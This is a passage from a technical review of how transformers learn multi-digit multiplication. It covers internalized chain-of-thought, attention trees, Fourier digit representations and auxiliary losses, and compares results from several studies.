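Other researchers keep the positions of the deleted tokens and fill them with placeholders. *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs* (2025) uses a task in which a text passes through a series of translations, each with its own phrasebook. For the first 10% of training, the model gets all the intermediate translations. Placeholder tokens then gradually replace them, starting with the earliest, and from 60% onward only placeholders remain. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* also puts zeros in place of the steps it removes from its parity model, though it removes them a whole level at a time.

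Placeholders carry no intermediate results, but the network can compute and store results at their positions in a single pass. Deletion removes one of these positions at every stage of training, so a network that learns the task with placeholders might be unable to learn it by deletion.

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, adopted the staged removal and the optimizer resets but replaced the deleted steps with continuous thoughts, which are hidden states fed back as inputs. They removed a whole reasoning step at each stage instead of one token. They report that training in stages was very beneficial, so the gradual approach seems useful even when the model keeps some extra passes for reasoning.

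*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) applies the original method, stepwise internalization, to a model with 1.6 million parameters. The written steps spell out a route through a graph, and after they are removed the model has to plan the route without writing it down. It planned perfectly on the simpler graphs, up to six steps deep with two branches, but its accuracy collapsed on deeper or more widely branching graphs. The paper attributes the collapse to the small model's capacity. As with 11-digit multiplication, a failed run alone is not enough to establish this, because training may fail to find the solution even when the network has enough capacity.

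### What correct answers leave open

The accuracies rule out the strictest form of the vertical hypothesis, in which every written token gets its own layer. A nine-digit calculation has 246 tokens, but GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, and the model that Bai and colleagues analyzed has only two layers. These networks must do much of the work in parallel or spread it over the passes that produce the answer digits.

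Deng and colleagues also tried written steps that added the partial results in pairs instead of keeping a running sum. This should be easier for a network that internalized the steps literally and in order, because adding nine results then takes four rounds instead of eight. Accuracy was about the same, at 95% on nine-digit products, and the model again failed on 11 digits. This is weak evidence against the model having learned a literal copy of the written procedure, although something other than the additions may have limited its accuracy.

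Further measurements of behaviour could narrow the possibilities. Exact-match accuracy does not show whether the errors of a model that gets 95% of products right fall on the middle digits, which depend on the most digit pairs, or after long chains of carries. The test problems also had the same number of digits as the training problems, so the scores do not show whether a model has learned a procedure that works for shorter or longer numbers.

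Even perfect accuracy would not show whether a network multiplies row by row or column by column. For 17 × 34 = 578, the written steps go row by row: 17 × 4 = 68 and 17 × 30 = 510, so the tens digit is 6 + 1 = 7. A network could keep this procedure and hold 68 and 510 in its hidden states. It could also work column by column, adding the digit products 1 × 4 and 7 × 3 to get 25, then adding the 2 carried from 7 × 4 = 28 to get 27, writing the 7 and carrying the 2. The 27 appears only in this second method, which never produces 68 or 510. Both methods produce 578, so once the written steps are gone, the training loss does not favour either.

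## How a two-layer model multiplies four-digit numbers without written steps

Bai and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads per layer, which is much easier to examine than the 12-layer GPT-2 Small. The model started from random weights rather than pre-trained ones, so none of its skill came from ordinary text. It trained on 80,800 four-digit multiplications, a tenth as many as Deng and colleagues used and about 0.1% of all possible pairs. The written steps were removed at the same pace as in Deng's training, and the loss settled after 13 epochs.

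The finished network answered all 1,000 held-out test problems correctly, though its true error rate could be as high as about 0.3%. The same architecture gets only about 1% right after direct training on the same problems. According to Bai and colleagues, two layers with four heads is the simplest design in which stepwise internalization succeeds and direct training fails.

One example is 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965. The model reads both numbers with the units digit first, as 1338*5105, followed by fixed separator symbols. It then produces the answer in the same order, as 56997714. The written steps that training removed listed the partial products 41,655, 83,310, 0 and 41,655,000, with running totals.

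### Column sums, carries and column totals

The same product can also be worked out column by column. Let a_0 be the units digit of the first number, a_1 its tens digit and so on, and number the digits b_j of the second number and c_k of the answer in the same way. The partial product a_i b_j counts towards column i + j, because a_i stands for a_i × 10^i and b_j for b_j × 10^j. With r_k for the carry-in of column k, and r_0 = 0, the whole procedure is

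s_k = Σ_{i+j=k} a_i b_j

ĉ_k = s_k + r_k

c_k = ĉ_k mod 10

r_{k+1} = ⌊ĉ_k / 10⌋

The third line keeps the last digit of the column total ĉ_k as the answer digit, and the fourth carries the remaining digits to the next column.

| Column k | Partial products | Column sum s_k | Carry-in r_k | Column total ĉ_k | Answer digit c_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1×5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1×1 + 3×5 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 6 |
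| 2 | 1×0 + 3×1 + 3×5 | 18 | 1 | 19 | 9 |
| 3 | 1×5 + 3×0 + 3×1 + 8×5 | 48 | 1 | 49 | 9 |
| 4 | 3×5 + 3×0 + 8×1 | 23 | 4 | 27 | 7 |
| 5 | 3×5 + 8×0 | 15 | 2 | 17 | 7 |
| 6 | 8×5 | 40 | 1 | 41 | 1 |
| 7 | none | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Columns 2 and 3 both produce a 9, but column 2 carries 1 and column 3 carries 4, so the network can't determine the carry from the last digit it output. When two numbers are added, the carry is always 0 or 1, but in four-digit multiplication it can be as large as 35, as in column 4 of 9999 × 9999.

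Because of carries, c_k can depend on every partial product a_i b_j with i + j ≤ k. The units digit can depend on one product, the tens digit on three, the hundreds digit on six and the thousands digit on ten, and those ten already involve all eight input digits. For example, changing 8331 to 8332 raises the product to 41,784,980 and changes its ten-thousands digit from 7 to 8. The units digit of the first number isn't used in any partial product in the ten-thousands column (column 4), but increasing it raises the total of column 3 from 49 to 54, so column 4 receives a carry of 5 instead of 4.

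This reliance on distant digits comes partly from writing the numbers in a line. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, instead puts two binary numbers into a grid where cell (i, j) contains the product of bit i of one number and bit j of the other. Multiplication then requires only exchanges between neighbouring cells, as products move diagonally into their columns and carries move one cell along. A network with 321 parameters learned this local rule from numbers of up to 6 bits and, by applying it repeatedly, made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 bits. Wei concludes that the long-range dependency comes from combining one-dimensional text with a network of fixed depth, not from multiplication itself.

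Wei's grid, though, contains every partial product from the start, which removes much of the difficulty. The training also corrects the network on each intermediate step, and the network can take more steps for longer numbers. Bai and colleagues' transformer has only two layers and receives the digits in a line, so it has to bring the right pairs together itself.

### Carrying without going column by column

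The carries in the table look like a chain in which each column has to wait for the one before. Substituting the equations into each other removes the chain:

s_k + s_{k−1}/10 + s_{k−2}/100 + … + s_0/10^k = ĉ_k + 0.c_{k−1}c_{k−2}…c_0

For column 4 of the example, the left side is 23 + 4.8 + 0.18 + 0.016 + 0.0005 = 27.9965. The decimals are the answer digits 9, 9, 6 and 5, which the network has already produced. Subtracting them leaves the column total, 27. A network that has the partial products and can read its earlier output could therefore find any column total with a single weighted sum, without computing a carry separately.

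The network could even ignore the columns below k − 2. Using only columns k, k − 1 and k − 2 and the last two emitted digits gives a result that is too small by r_{k−2}/100. This error is never more than 0.35, so rounding to the nearest whole number corrects it. In the example, the result is 23 + 4.8 + 0.18 − 0.9 − 0.09 = 26.99, which rounds to 27. The emitted digits thus contain useful information about the lower columns, even though they do not reveal the carry by themselves. Bai and colleagues did not trace how their network gets from pairs of digits to column totals, so this is only one method it might use. But it shows that two layers may be enough for a calculation that takes eight columns on paper.

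### Do the answer digits depend on the right inputs?

Bai and colleagues first used their digit-swapping test to check which input digits affect each answer digit. In the network with internalized steps, the logits for answer digit c_k depend on the digits a_i and b_i with i ≤ k, as the arithmetic requires. The directly trained network lacks some of these dependencies for the middle digits of the answer.

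Some of the effects should be small even in a model that multiplies perfectly. Changing the units digit of the first number changes the product by less than 90,000, so it changes the ten-millions digit in fewer than 1% of cases. The logits are a more sensitive measure of these effects than the output digit, because they can change without affecting which digit scores highest.

For the second test, Bai and colleagues fitted linear probes to predict the column total ĉ_k from the second layer's hidden states, between the attention heads and the MLP, at the position where the network predicts c_k. The probes had smaller errors than those fitted to the directly trained network.

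This result is some evidence that the network multiplies column by column rather than row by row, as its written steps did. The last addition in those steps, 124,965 + 41,655,000, needs only 2 + 5 = 7 in the ten-thousands column, but the probes test for a total of 27 there.

The probes cannot settle the question alone, because a linear probe can do some of the arithmetic itself. Suppose the hidden state contained just the input digits, each stored as a plain number, and no products. If digits are spread evenly from 0 to 9, the best linear estimate of a product is

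a · b ≈ 4.5a + 4.5b − 20.25,

which accounts for 83% of the variance of the true products. It accounts for the same share of the variance of a column sum, since the products in a column have no digits in common. A probe could therefore follow the totals fairly closely in a network that had never multiplied anything. Its errors would still be large. For column 3, the estimate would be off by about 13 on average, so a probe has to do much better than that to show that the network computed the products.

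A probe could compute the weighted sum for ĉ_k itself, so even exact predictions from it would not show that the network had added the products. To find out how the network combines the digits, Bai and colleagues looked at its attention heads.

### The attention tree for the hundreds digit

Bai and colleagues examined the attention weights at every position and found that the network with internalized steps attends sparsely, in two stages. In the first layer, a head attends mainly to two digits, one from each number. In the second layer, heads attend to earlier positions where the first layer has already combined such pairs. These connections form a tree with the answer digit at the root and the input digits as leaves.

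Take the hundreds digit c_2, which requires six pairs. Its own column contains (a_0, b_2), (a_1, b_1) and (a_2, b_0), which are (1, 0), (3, 1) and (3, 5) in 8331 × 5015. The carry-in depends on (a_0, b_0), (a_0, b_1) and (a_1, b_0), which are (1, 5), (1, 1) and (3, 5). The network gets from these digits to the answer as follows:

1. As it processes the text from left to right, first-layer heads at various positions attend to these pairs. The second number comes after the first, and attention cannot look ahead, so a pair (a_i, b_j) can meet no earlier than the position of b_j.
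2. Each head adds a mixture of its two digits to the hidden state at its position, and the first-layer MLP then processes that state. Bai and colleagues describe this as caching the partial product. None of it appears in the output text.
3. The network predicts c_2 at the position of the digit before it, c_1. There, the second-layer heads attend to the earlier positions that contain the required pairs and copy in their contents.
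4. The second-layer MLP and the output map convert the collected information into logits. In the example the highest should be that of 9, the last digit of the column total 19.

With four heads, the first layer can bring together four digit pairs at a single position. Six pairs therefore require at least two positions, and all 16 pairs in a four-digit multiplication require at least four. The network has enough positions because it can use those of the second number's digits, the separators and the answer digits it has already produced.

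The model can use one stored pair for several answer digits. The pair (a_1, b_0) contributes directly to the tens digit and, through the carry, to the hundreds digit and sometimes higher digits. The trees for different answer digits therefore share branches, so Bai and colleagues describe the whole structure as a directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way links without loops.

The two-layer design also explains why the second layer has to return to the pairs to work out the carry. Second-layer attention can read only what the first layer has produced. When the network moves on from c_1 to the next digit, it therefore can't fetch the column 1 total that its second layer may have computed, even though the carry into column 2 would follow easily from that total. Unless the first layer has already worked out the carry, the network must work it out again for every answer digit. A deeper network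 could pass it along. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, tested this with activation patching in a six-layer network they trained directly, and found stored information about the carry that affected the output.

In terms of the three hypotheses, the tree is mostly parallel. The first layer combines many pairs of digits at once, and the only fixed order is that the second layer combines those pairs afterward. The written steps multiplied by each digit of the second number in order, but the two layers don't follow that order.

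### Heads that mix two digits

The tree shows which digits meet. To see what happens when they do, consider a first-layer head that puts weight α on a digit a of the first number and the remaining 1 − α on a digit b of the second. The head applies a linear map to each vector before mixing them. If the results are u_a and w_b, its output is

o(a, b) = α u_a + (1 − α) w_b.

There are ten possible vectors u_a and ten possible vectors w_b, so the head has 100 possible outputs, each the sum of one u_a and one w_b. The set of all these sums is called a Minkowski sum. It consists of ten clusters, one for each value of a, and each cluster contains ten points, one for each value of b.

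The covariance of the outputs, which describes how far they spread in each direction, shows how the clusters are arranged. If the two digits vary independently, there is no term for their varying together, and

Cov(o) = α² Σ_u + (1 − α)² Σ_w,

where Σ_u and Σ_w are the covariances of the two sets of digit vectors. Within one cluster a is fixed, so the first term disappears and the covariance is (1 − α)² Σ_w. Every cluster therefore has the same shape. The first term describes how the centres of the clusters spread out.

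The head uses the same linear map for both digits. If the digits also have the same code at both positions, apart from a constant shift that marks the position, then Σ_u and Σ_w are equal. Calling both Σ gives

Cov(o) = (α² + (1 − α)²) Σ.

The whole set then spreads along the same directions as each cluster. A plot along the main directions of spread shows the digits in a pattern, with a smaller copy of the pattern at each of its points. With α = 0.7, each copy is 0.3/0.7 = 43% as large as the pattern formed by the copies' centres. With α = 0.5, each copy is as large as that pattern, so the clusters overlap, and the outputs for (3, 5) and (5, 3) coincide. Bai and colleagues found this nested arrangement in the outputs of their network's heads.

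The arrangement follows almost entirely from how attention works. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of the image model DINO, proves a related result for any attention block with several heads. Each head can output weighted averages of the vectors it reads, and the block adds its heads' outputs, so the block's possible outputs lie in a Minkowski sum. Finding Minkowski sums in a multiplication network is therefore not evidence that it multiplies. The nested clusters show that a head's weights stay nearly the same whatever the two digits are, because weights that varied with the digits would distort the copies. The head therefore selects digits by position and passes on both values.

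### A weighted sum is not a product

Bai and colleagues write that the heads implement partial products by forming Minkowski sums. A weighted sum contains the information needed for a product, but it is not yet the product. Any linear reading of o(a, b) splits into one part that depends on a and another that depends on b. If f is such a reading, then for any digits

f(a, b) + f(a′, b′) = f(a, b′) + f(a′, b).

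Products break this rule. With the digit pairs (3, 5) and (1, 1), the left side is 15 + 1 = 16, while the right side is 3 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 8. The network needs a nonlinear operation to get from the mixture to the product, and the first-layer MLP, which comes directly after the heads, is the obvious candidate. One way to do it uses squares:

a · b = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²) / 4

An MLP can approximate squares, or it could learn a separate response for each of the 100 points. The second-layer MLP might also do some of the multiplication, after the second-layer heads collect the mixtures. The attention weights are compatible with all of these possibilities.

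The mixture must also preserve enough information to tell different pairs of digits apart, which depends on how the network represents digits. If it represented them as points along a line, a head with equal weights would give the same output for 1 and 4 as for 2 and 3, since both pairs add up to 5. The pairs have different products, 4 and 6, but no later layer could tell them apart from that head's output alone. Unequal weights or a digit representation with more dimensions can avoid such collisions.

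### Digits on a pentagonal prism

Bai and colleagues found that their network represents digits with a combination of waves, known as a Fourier code. For a digit n they use six functions:

Φ(n) = [1, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10), cos(2πn/5), sin(2πn/5), (−1)^n]

The first of the six functions is constant. The second and third together place the digits on a circle that takes ten steps to go round, and the fourth and fifth place them on a circle that takes five. The sixth is 1 for even digits and −1 for odd ones.

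Together, the five-step circle and the even-odd function place the ten digits at the corners of a pentagonal prism, one at each corner. On the circle, digits that differ by five share a position, so the ten digits occupy the five corners of a regular pentagon. The even-odd function then separates the two digits at each of these corners, putting the even digit on one level and the odd digit on the other.

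| Angle on the pentagon | 0° | 72° | 144° | 216° | 288° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even digit | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Odd digit | 5 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 9 |

This code suits the last step of the calculation, which turns a column total into an answer digit. The functions repeat every ten steps when extended to larger numbers, so 7, 17 and 27 all have the same code, and a network that represents a column total this way has already dropped the tens. For example, 27 is odd and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, so the table puts it at 2 × 72° = 144° on the odd level, the same position as 7.

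The prism also helps with mixtures of digits. If a head adds two corners with equal weights, the sum always determines the last digit of the two digits' product, because the pentagon part gives both remainders after division by 5 and the other part gives how many of the digits are odd. The sum doesn't always determine the tens digit. For example, the corners for 0 and 1 have the same sum as the corners for 5 and 6, but the products are 0 and 30. The ten-step circle distinguishes these pairs, so a network with the complete code could recover every product. It is unknown whether this network's MLPs use any of these properties.

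To measure how well the code fits, Bai and colleagues compared it with the embedding matrix, which holds the vector for each input digit; the output weights of the final MLP; and the last hidden state for 1,000 validation problems. They multiplied the output weights and the hidden states by the embedding matrix, so that all three gave lists of ten numbers, one for each digit. They then fitted the six functions to each list and computed R², the share of the variation that the fit explains.

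| Part of the network | Median R², six functions |
|---|---|
| Digit embeddings | 0.84 |
| Output weights of the final MLP | 0.95 |
| Last hidden state | 0.99 |

Six functions should explain some of the variation in any list of ten numbers. One of the six is constant, and the other five span five of the nine remaining dimensions, so random lists would give an average R² of 5/9, or 0.56. A list with a high score for the correct digit and equal scores for the other nine would also give exactly 0.56. Correct answers alone therefore don't explain the fit of 0.99 for the last hidden state.

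However, the three results are not independent. Multiplying by the embedding matrix gives weighted sums of the lists for the embeddings, so any wave pattern in the first measurement carries over to the second and third. Their higher values still suggest that the later parts of the network rely mainly on the directions in which the pattern is cleanest.

Bai and colleagues also report a perfect fit, R² = 1, when they add the remaining waves, which go round the circle three and four times in ten steps. They describe the larger basis as eight-dimensional, but it has ten functions. Ten independent functions fit any ten numbers exactly, so any network would have given a perfect fit.

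A network can also multiply using a digit code other than the prism. In the network of Satariyan and colleagues, the digit embeddings lie on a single circle in order of value, so the ten-step waves dominate.

### Trigonometric addition in larger models

The choice of waves comes from earlier work on addition in pre-trained language models. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters add two numbers below 100. They found that the hidden state for a number a is close to a linear function of a and of cosines and sines of a with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this shape a generalized helix, because moving around a circle while advancing steadily along a line traces a helix. The code that Bai and colleagues fitted leaves out the period of 100, which single digits don't need, and the linear term,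 which they apparently don't need either.

When numbers are represented as angles, a model can add them by combining rotations. If 3 is a turn of 3 × 36° and 4 is a turn of 4 × 36°, the two turns together make 7 × 36°. Kantamneni and Tegmark traced this process in GPT-J, a 28-layer model. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for both numbers to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and MLPs from layer 19 onward convert it into an answer.

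The researchers also tested whether the model uses the helix. In a problem with the wrong first number, they replaced that number's hidden state and measured how far the logit of the right answer rose. The replacement was the actual state from the correct problem, then just the helix fitted to that state, then just its components along the nine directions in which the states vary most. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order did not produce such a rise.

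| State inserted | Rise in logit, a + b | Rise in logit, a × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual hidden state | 8.34 | 7.86 |
| Fitted helix | 7.21 | 5.16 |
| Nine main directions | 6.13 | 6.65 |

For addition, the helix works better than the general-purpose description and nearly as well as the full state. For multiplication by 1.5, it works less well than the nine main directions, so the model probably uses information about the numbers that the helix doesn't capture. Multiplying by a constant is also simpler than multiplying two changing digits, because only one input varies. These results therefore make it plausible that the model uses a Fourier code to add up columns, but give less support for the idea that it uses one to form the partial products.

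In both studies, the unknown part lies inside the MLPs. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected that GPT-J combines the helices with identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, which contain products of the two inputs, but they could not isolate this computation. A similar identity could help with multiplication, since

cos a cos b = (cos(a + b) + cos(a − b)) / 2.

Bai and colleagues describe the inputs to their network's first MLP and what can be decoded with probes after the second layer's attention, but not the steps in between. They also do not trace how the final MLP reduces a column total to its last digit.

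### Missing causal tests

Bai and colleagues call the stored mixtures a cache, which implies that the second layer depends on them. The attention weights are strong evidence for this, because the second layer attends to the positions where the first layer combined the right pairs of digits. But a head can attend to a position and copy something else from it, or copy something that later computation ignores. The September 2025 version of their paper does not report removing or replacing what the network stores at these positions.

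Activation patching would give a clear test of whether the network uses stored digit pairs in the way the tree suggests. Suppose one first-layer head has stored the pair (a_1, b_1) of 8331 × 5015, which is (3, 1). An experimenter could replace that head's output at that position with its output for 8341 × 5015, where the pair is (4, 1), and leave everything else unchanged. If every answer digit gets this pair only from that output, the sum of column 2 rises by one and the network should print 41,780,065, which is 100 more than before. The product of 8341 and 5015 is 41,830,115, because the changed digit also enters three other partial products. Printing 41,780,065 would therefore show that the network uses this stored pair as the tree suggests.

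*Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) describes a simpler test of this type. It divides the multiplication of a long number by a single digit into subtasks, such as working out the carry from the previous digit, and reports how switching off parts of the attention one at a time affects one multiplication subtask. Similar experiments on Bai and colleagues' network could show which attention heads it needs for each answer digit.

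It is also unclear how much the tree would vary between networks. When Bai and colleagues trained the same architecture without written steps but with an extra loss for the column totals, it reached 99% accuracy on four-digit multiplication and formed a similar tree in its first layer. However, one of its second-layer heads attended at once to all the digits needed for an answer digit, instead of collecting them from stored pairs.

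## Why direct training never learns the middle digits

Bai and colleagues also trained the same two-layer network directly, on the same 80,800 problems without written steps. Its loss stopped falling after 13 epochs, when it got about 1% of products right, and it was no better after 60 epochs. It did equally badly on its training problems, so it had not memorized them. A network with 12 layers and eight heads per layer also reached only 1%.

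Both networks did much better on individual digits. The small one got 81% right and the large one got 80%. An answer with seven correct digits out of eight still counts as wrong, so a few hard digits can make nearly every product wrong.

### The outer digits come first

Bai and colleagues tracked the loss of each answer digit during training and the size of its gradient, which measures how strongly that digit's loss drives changes to the network's weights. The network learns the units digit c_0, the tens digit c_1 and the leading digit c_7 almost immediately. Their gradients appear within the first few updates and fall to near zero along with their losses. The network takes longer to learn the hundreds digit c_2 and never learns the other four, c_3 to c_6.

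Once the network has learned c_2, only these four digits have any loss left, so all the remaining gradient comes from them. Their losses still don't fall. Bai and colleagues conclude that the network is stuck in a local optimum, a setting of the weights that no small change can improve. Their measurements fit this conclusion but don't prove it, because they show the size of the gradients but not their direction. The gradients from different problems might cancel out, as they do at a local optimum, or the network might be crossing a flat stretch that it would eventually leave. Sixty epochs without progress make a flat stretch less likely but don't rule it out.

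The 81% figure does not quite match these loss curves. A network that always got four digits right and guessed the four middle digits would score 55%. To score 81%, a network would have to get 62% of the middle digits right. If its errors on different digits were independent, about 4% or more of its products would then be entirely correct. The 81% may include the fixed separator symbols, which are easy to predict.

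The lowest digits are easy to learn because they depend on few partial products. The leading digit can depend on all 16, but the network could estimate it. In training, the network receives the correct earlier digits when predicting each digit, so for 8331 × 5015 it only has to fill in the first digit of ?1,779,965. The candidates are 10 million apart, and the rough product 8300 × 5000 = 41,500,000 is close enough to identify 41,779,965. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) describes a similar possibility for pre-trained models, which could get the first digit of 592 × 392 from 600 × 400.

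The middle digits are hard to compute from either end of the product. Estimating from the leading digit takes more precision with each digit further in. The estimate must be within 5 million of the product to settle c_7, within 500,000 to settle c_6 and within 50,000 to settle c_5. A network that works upward from the units must get more partial products exactly right with each column.

Both networks learn the hundreds digit, so it can also be used to compare the two training methods. In the network with internalized steps, the last hidden states at that position form the pentagonal prism. In the directly trained network, Bai and colleagues saw no obvious pattern along the three directions in which the states vary most, so a network can apparently get an answer digit right without the prism.

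### An extra loss for the column totals

Bai and colleagues reasoned that the directly trained network fails because it never learns to combine all the partial products that a middle digit needs. The column total ĉ_k summarizes them, so they trained the network to compute it. They attached a linear readout to two of the four heads in the second layer. At the position where the network predicts c_k, head h outputs a vector o_k^h, and the readout turns it into a single number:

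z_k^h = w_h · o_k^h

Training adjusts the weights w_h along with the rest of the network. The extra loss is the average squared difference between these numbers and the true column totals, over both heads and all eight answer digits:

L_aux = (1/2) Σ_h (1/8) Σ_{k=0}^{7} (z_k^h − ĉ_k)²

The total loss is then

L = L_answer + λ L_aux,

where L_answer is the usual loss for predicting the next token and λ sets the weight of the extra loss. Bai and colleagues do not report the value of λ.

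For 8331 × 5015, the eight targets are 5, 16, 19, 49, 27, 17, 41 and 4. A readout of 45 where the target is 49 adds 16 to the sum of squares. The readouts are used only in training and don't feed into the answer, so the finished network has the same two layers and makes the same number of passes as before.

The extra loss also affects what the first layer learns. If a second-layer head's attention doesn't vary with the digits, the head computes a weighted sum with fixed weights, which can't multiply two digits. It can then produce an exact column total only if the first layer has already computed the partial products.

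With this loss, the two-layer network gets 99% of four-digit products right. It again learns c_0, c_1 and c_7 first, then works inwards through c_2, c_3, c_4 and c_6, and learns c_5 last. This order fits the idea that a network can work out the answer from both ends, though Bai and colleagues did not test whether this network estimates the upper digits.

The network trained with the extra loss forms an attention tree much like that of the network with internalized steps, but it also has a second-layer head that attends to all the digits a_0 to a_k and b_0 to b_k at once when predicting c_k. Such a head could supply a rough linear estimate of the column total, which would lower the squared error even before the network has learned any products, so the head may be a by-product of the extra loss. Bai and colleagues compared only the attention of the two networks, so it is unknown whether the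 two networks form and add the products in the same way.

### Is long range the cause?

Bai and colleagues take the success of the extra loss as support for their explanation that gradient descent on the answers alone does not lead a transformer to learn long-range dependencies. They stress that the network needed no chain of thought, but it did receive intermediate results during training. The answer contains only the last digit of each column total, and the extra loss supplies the amount carried to the next column. The experiment shows that supervising the eight totals in each problem is sufficient, but not which difficulty the supervision removed.

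Distance in the text is unlikely to explain why the network fails to learn the middle digits. The units digit of the first number, a_0, is the first token of the question, so it is the furthest from the answer. Computing c_0 requires a_0, yet c_0 is among the first digits the network learns. Bai and colleagues use "long-range dependency" to mean that c_k depends on every partial product in its own column and the columns below. This combines distance with the number of products, and the middle digits differ from the low ones mainly in the number of products.

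Direct training also barely rewards estimates that are nearly right. If the network's estimate of a column total is typically off by five, the last digit of that estimate is hardly better than a guess, so the loss on the answer digit barely improves until the estimate is much more accurate. By contrast, the squared error in the extra loss falls steadily as the estimate gets closer. Even a linear estimate from the separate digits follows the column sums fairly closely, so the extra loss rewards partial progress that barely changes the usual loss. Parity is an extreme case of the same problem because missing a single bit makes the answer a random guess, and theorists have proved that parity is hard to learn from answers alone.

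Adding many numbers in one pass may be difficult in itself. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes models that write out every partial product and then add them all in a single step. For 983 × 43, one model correctly wrote 36,000, 2,700, 3,200, 240, 120 and 9, but gave their sum as 43,992 instead of 42,269. These models got no multi-digit products right, even though all the numbers they had to add were in the text. The evidence is limited because the models wrote the leading digit of the sum first, which requires computing the carries in advance.

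A different extra loss could help separate these explanations. Researchers could train the first layer to predict individual partial products, each involving only two digits, and leave the column totals unsupervised. If the network then learned the middle digits, its original problem would have been forming the products rather than combining many of them.

### The order in which networks learn to multiply

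In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) began with a one-layer transformer that multiplies a five-digit number by a single digit. They sorted the answer digits in its training data by the work each one requires. The network first learned products that involve no carry, then products that produce a carry, together with the carry itself, and then digits that receive a carry from the column before. Digits that both receive a carry and pass one on came last. These are common in problems such as 47,134 × 9 = 424,206, where every column produces a carry.

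The loss for digits that receive a carry stayed level until the network could compute carries, and then fell. So a plateau can end once the network has learned what the next subtask requires. This makes it more plausible that Bai and colleagues' network lacked some prerequisite for the middle digits, but it doesn't show which one.

*Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, a later version of the study, tested whether different heads handle these subtasks by replacing the output of one head at a time with its average over the data. Disabling one head this way raised the loss on basic digit products from zero to 5.6. Disabling another raised the loss on carries to 7.8, and disabling the third raised the loss on chained carries to 6.2. For each subtask, disabling either of the other two heads raised the loss to 1.3 at most.

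Qiu and colleagues then let more digits of the second number vary. The table gives the percentage accuracy of one-layer networks on each answer digit when they write the units digit first. Each d is a digit that can take any value, and the first number always has five of them.

| Second number | c_0 | c_1 | c_2 | c_3 | c_4 | c_5 | c_6 | c_7 | c_8 | c_9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
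| 0000d | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| d000d | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 34 | 43 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ddddd | 100 | 36 | 13 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 33 | 100 |

The middle row, which covers problems such as 57,257 × 30,002, is the most informative. The product with the 2 occupies columns 0 to 5, and the product with the 3 occupies columns 4 to 9. Accuracy collapses in columns 4 and 5, where the two products overlap. The network handles carries well in the other columns, so its errors begin when it has to add two partial products in the same column. With five variable digits, nearly every column has such an overlap, and only the two outermost digits remain reliable.

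Bai and colleagues found the same pattern, but the cause may be different. Qiu and colleagues say the failure occurs because a single layer has no room for intermediate results. Bai and colleagues' two-layer network must have enough capacity, because the same architecture succeeds when it is trained differently.

Qiu and colleagues also tried three changes to the training on five-digit products: reversing the answer so that the units digit comes first, adding layers, and including more easy problems, in which the second number has only one nonzero digit. Accuracy was 0% with the original set-up, and neither reversal nor easy problems alone raised it. Extra layers raised it to 1.6% alone, 8.7% with reversal, 64.9% with easy problems, and 99.9% with both. In a separate test of depth with reversed answers, accuracy was 33.6% with two layers, 97.4% with four and 99.9% with 12.

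It is unclear how much of this is due to the easy problems. The later version of the study reports 79.1% for extra layers alone and 99.9% for extra layers with reversal, and does not list easy problems as a separate change. Both figures are identical to the 12-layer results in the 2024 comparison of depths, so those runs may have included easy problems that the later version doesn't mention. Bai and colleagues' 12-layer network had reversed answers but no added easy problems, and it scored 1% on shorter numbers, which is closer to the 2024 figures.

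### Direct training that works

If the digits are random, only about 160 of their 80,800 training problems should include a number with a single nonzero digit. Other researchers have had much more success with direct training when they trained networks on mixtures of short and long numbers. In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 Small from random weights on 300,000 products of numbers with one to five digits. They tested two changes of format, reversing the answer and padding shorter numbers with zeros so that every digit kept its place (1001 became 01001).

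Two more cases are models trained on mixed lengths. *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (2024) includes a small network, MiniGPT, trained on products of two- to four-digit numbers. Yang, Ding and colleagues introduced MathGLM in *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator* (2023) and credited its accuracy to sufficient training data. The accuracies below for MathGLM and the pre-trained GPT-2 Small come from Deng and colleagues.

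| Directly trained network | Training problems | Accuracy on 4 × 4 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues' networks, 2 or 12 layers | 80,800, four-digit only | 1% |
| GPT-2 Small, pre-trained | 808,000, four-digit only | 29% |
| GPT-2 Small from random weights, plain format | 300,000, one to five digits | 8% |
| the same, reversed answer | 300,000, one to five digits | 28% |
| the same, zero padding | 300,000, one to five digits | 73% |
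| the same, both changes | 300,000, one to five digits | 100% |
| MiniGPT | two to four digits | 80.5% |
| MathGLM, 100 million parameters | mixed arithmetic | 80% |
| MathGLM, 500 million parameters | mixed arithmetic | 90% |
| MathGLM, 2 billion parameters | mixed arithmetic | 95% |

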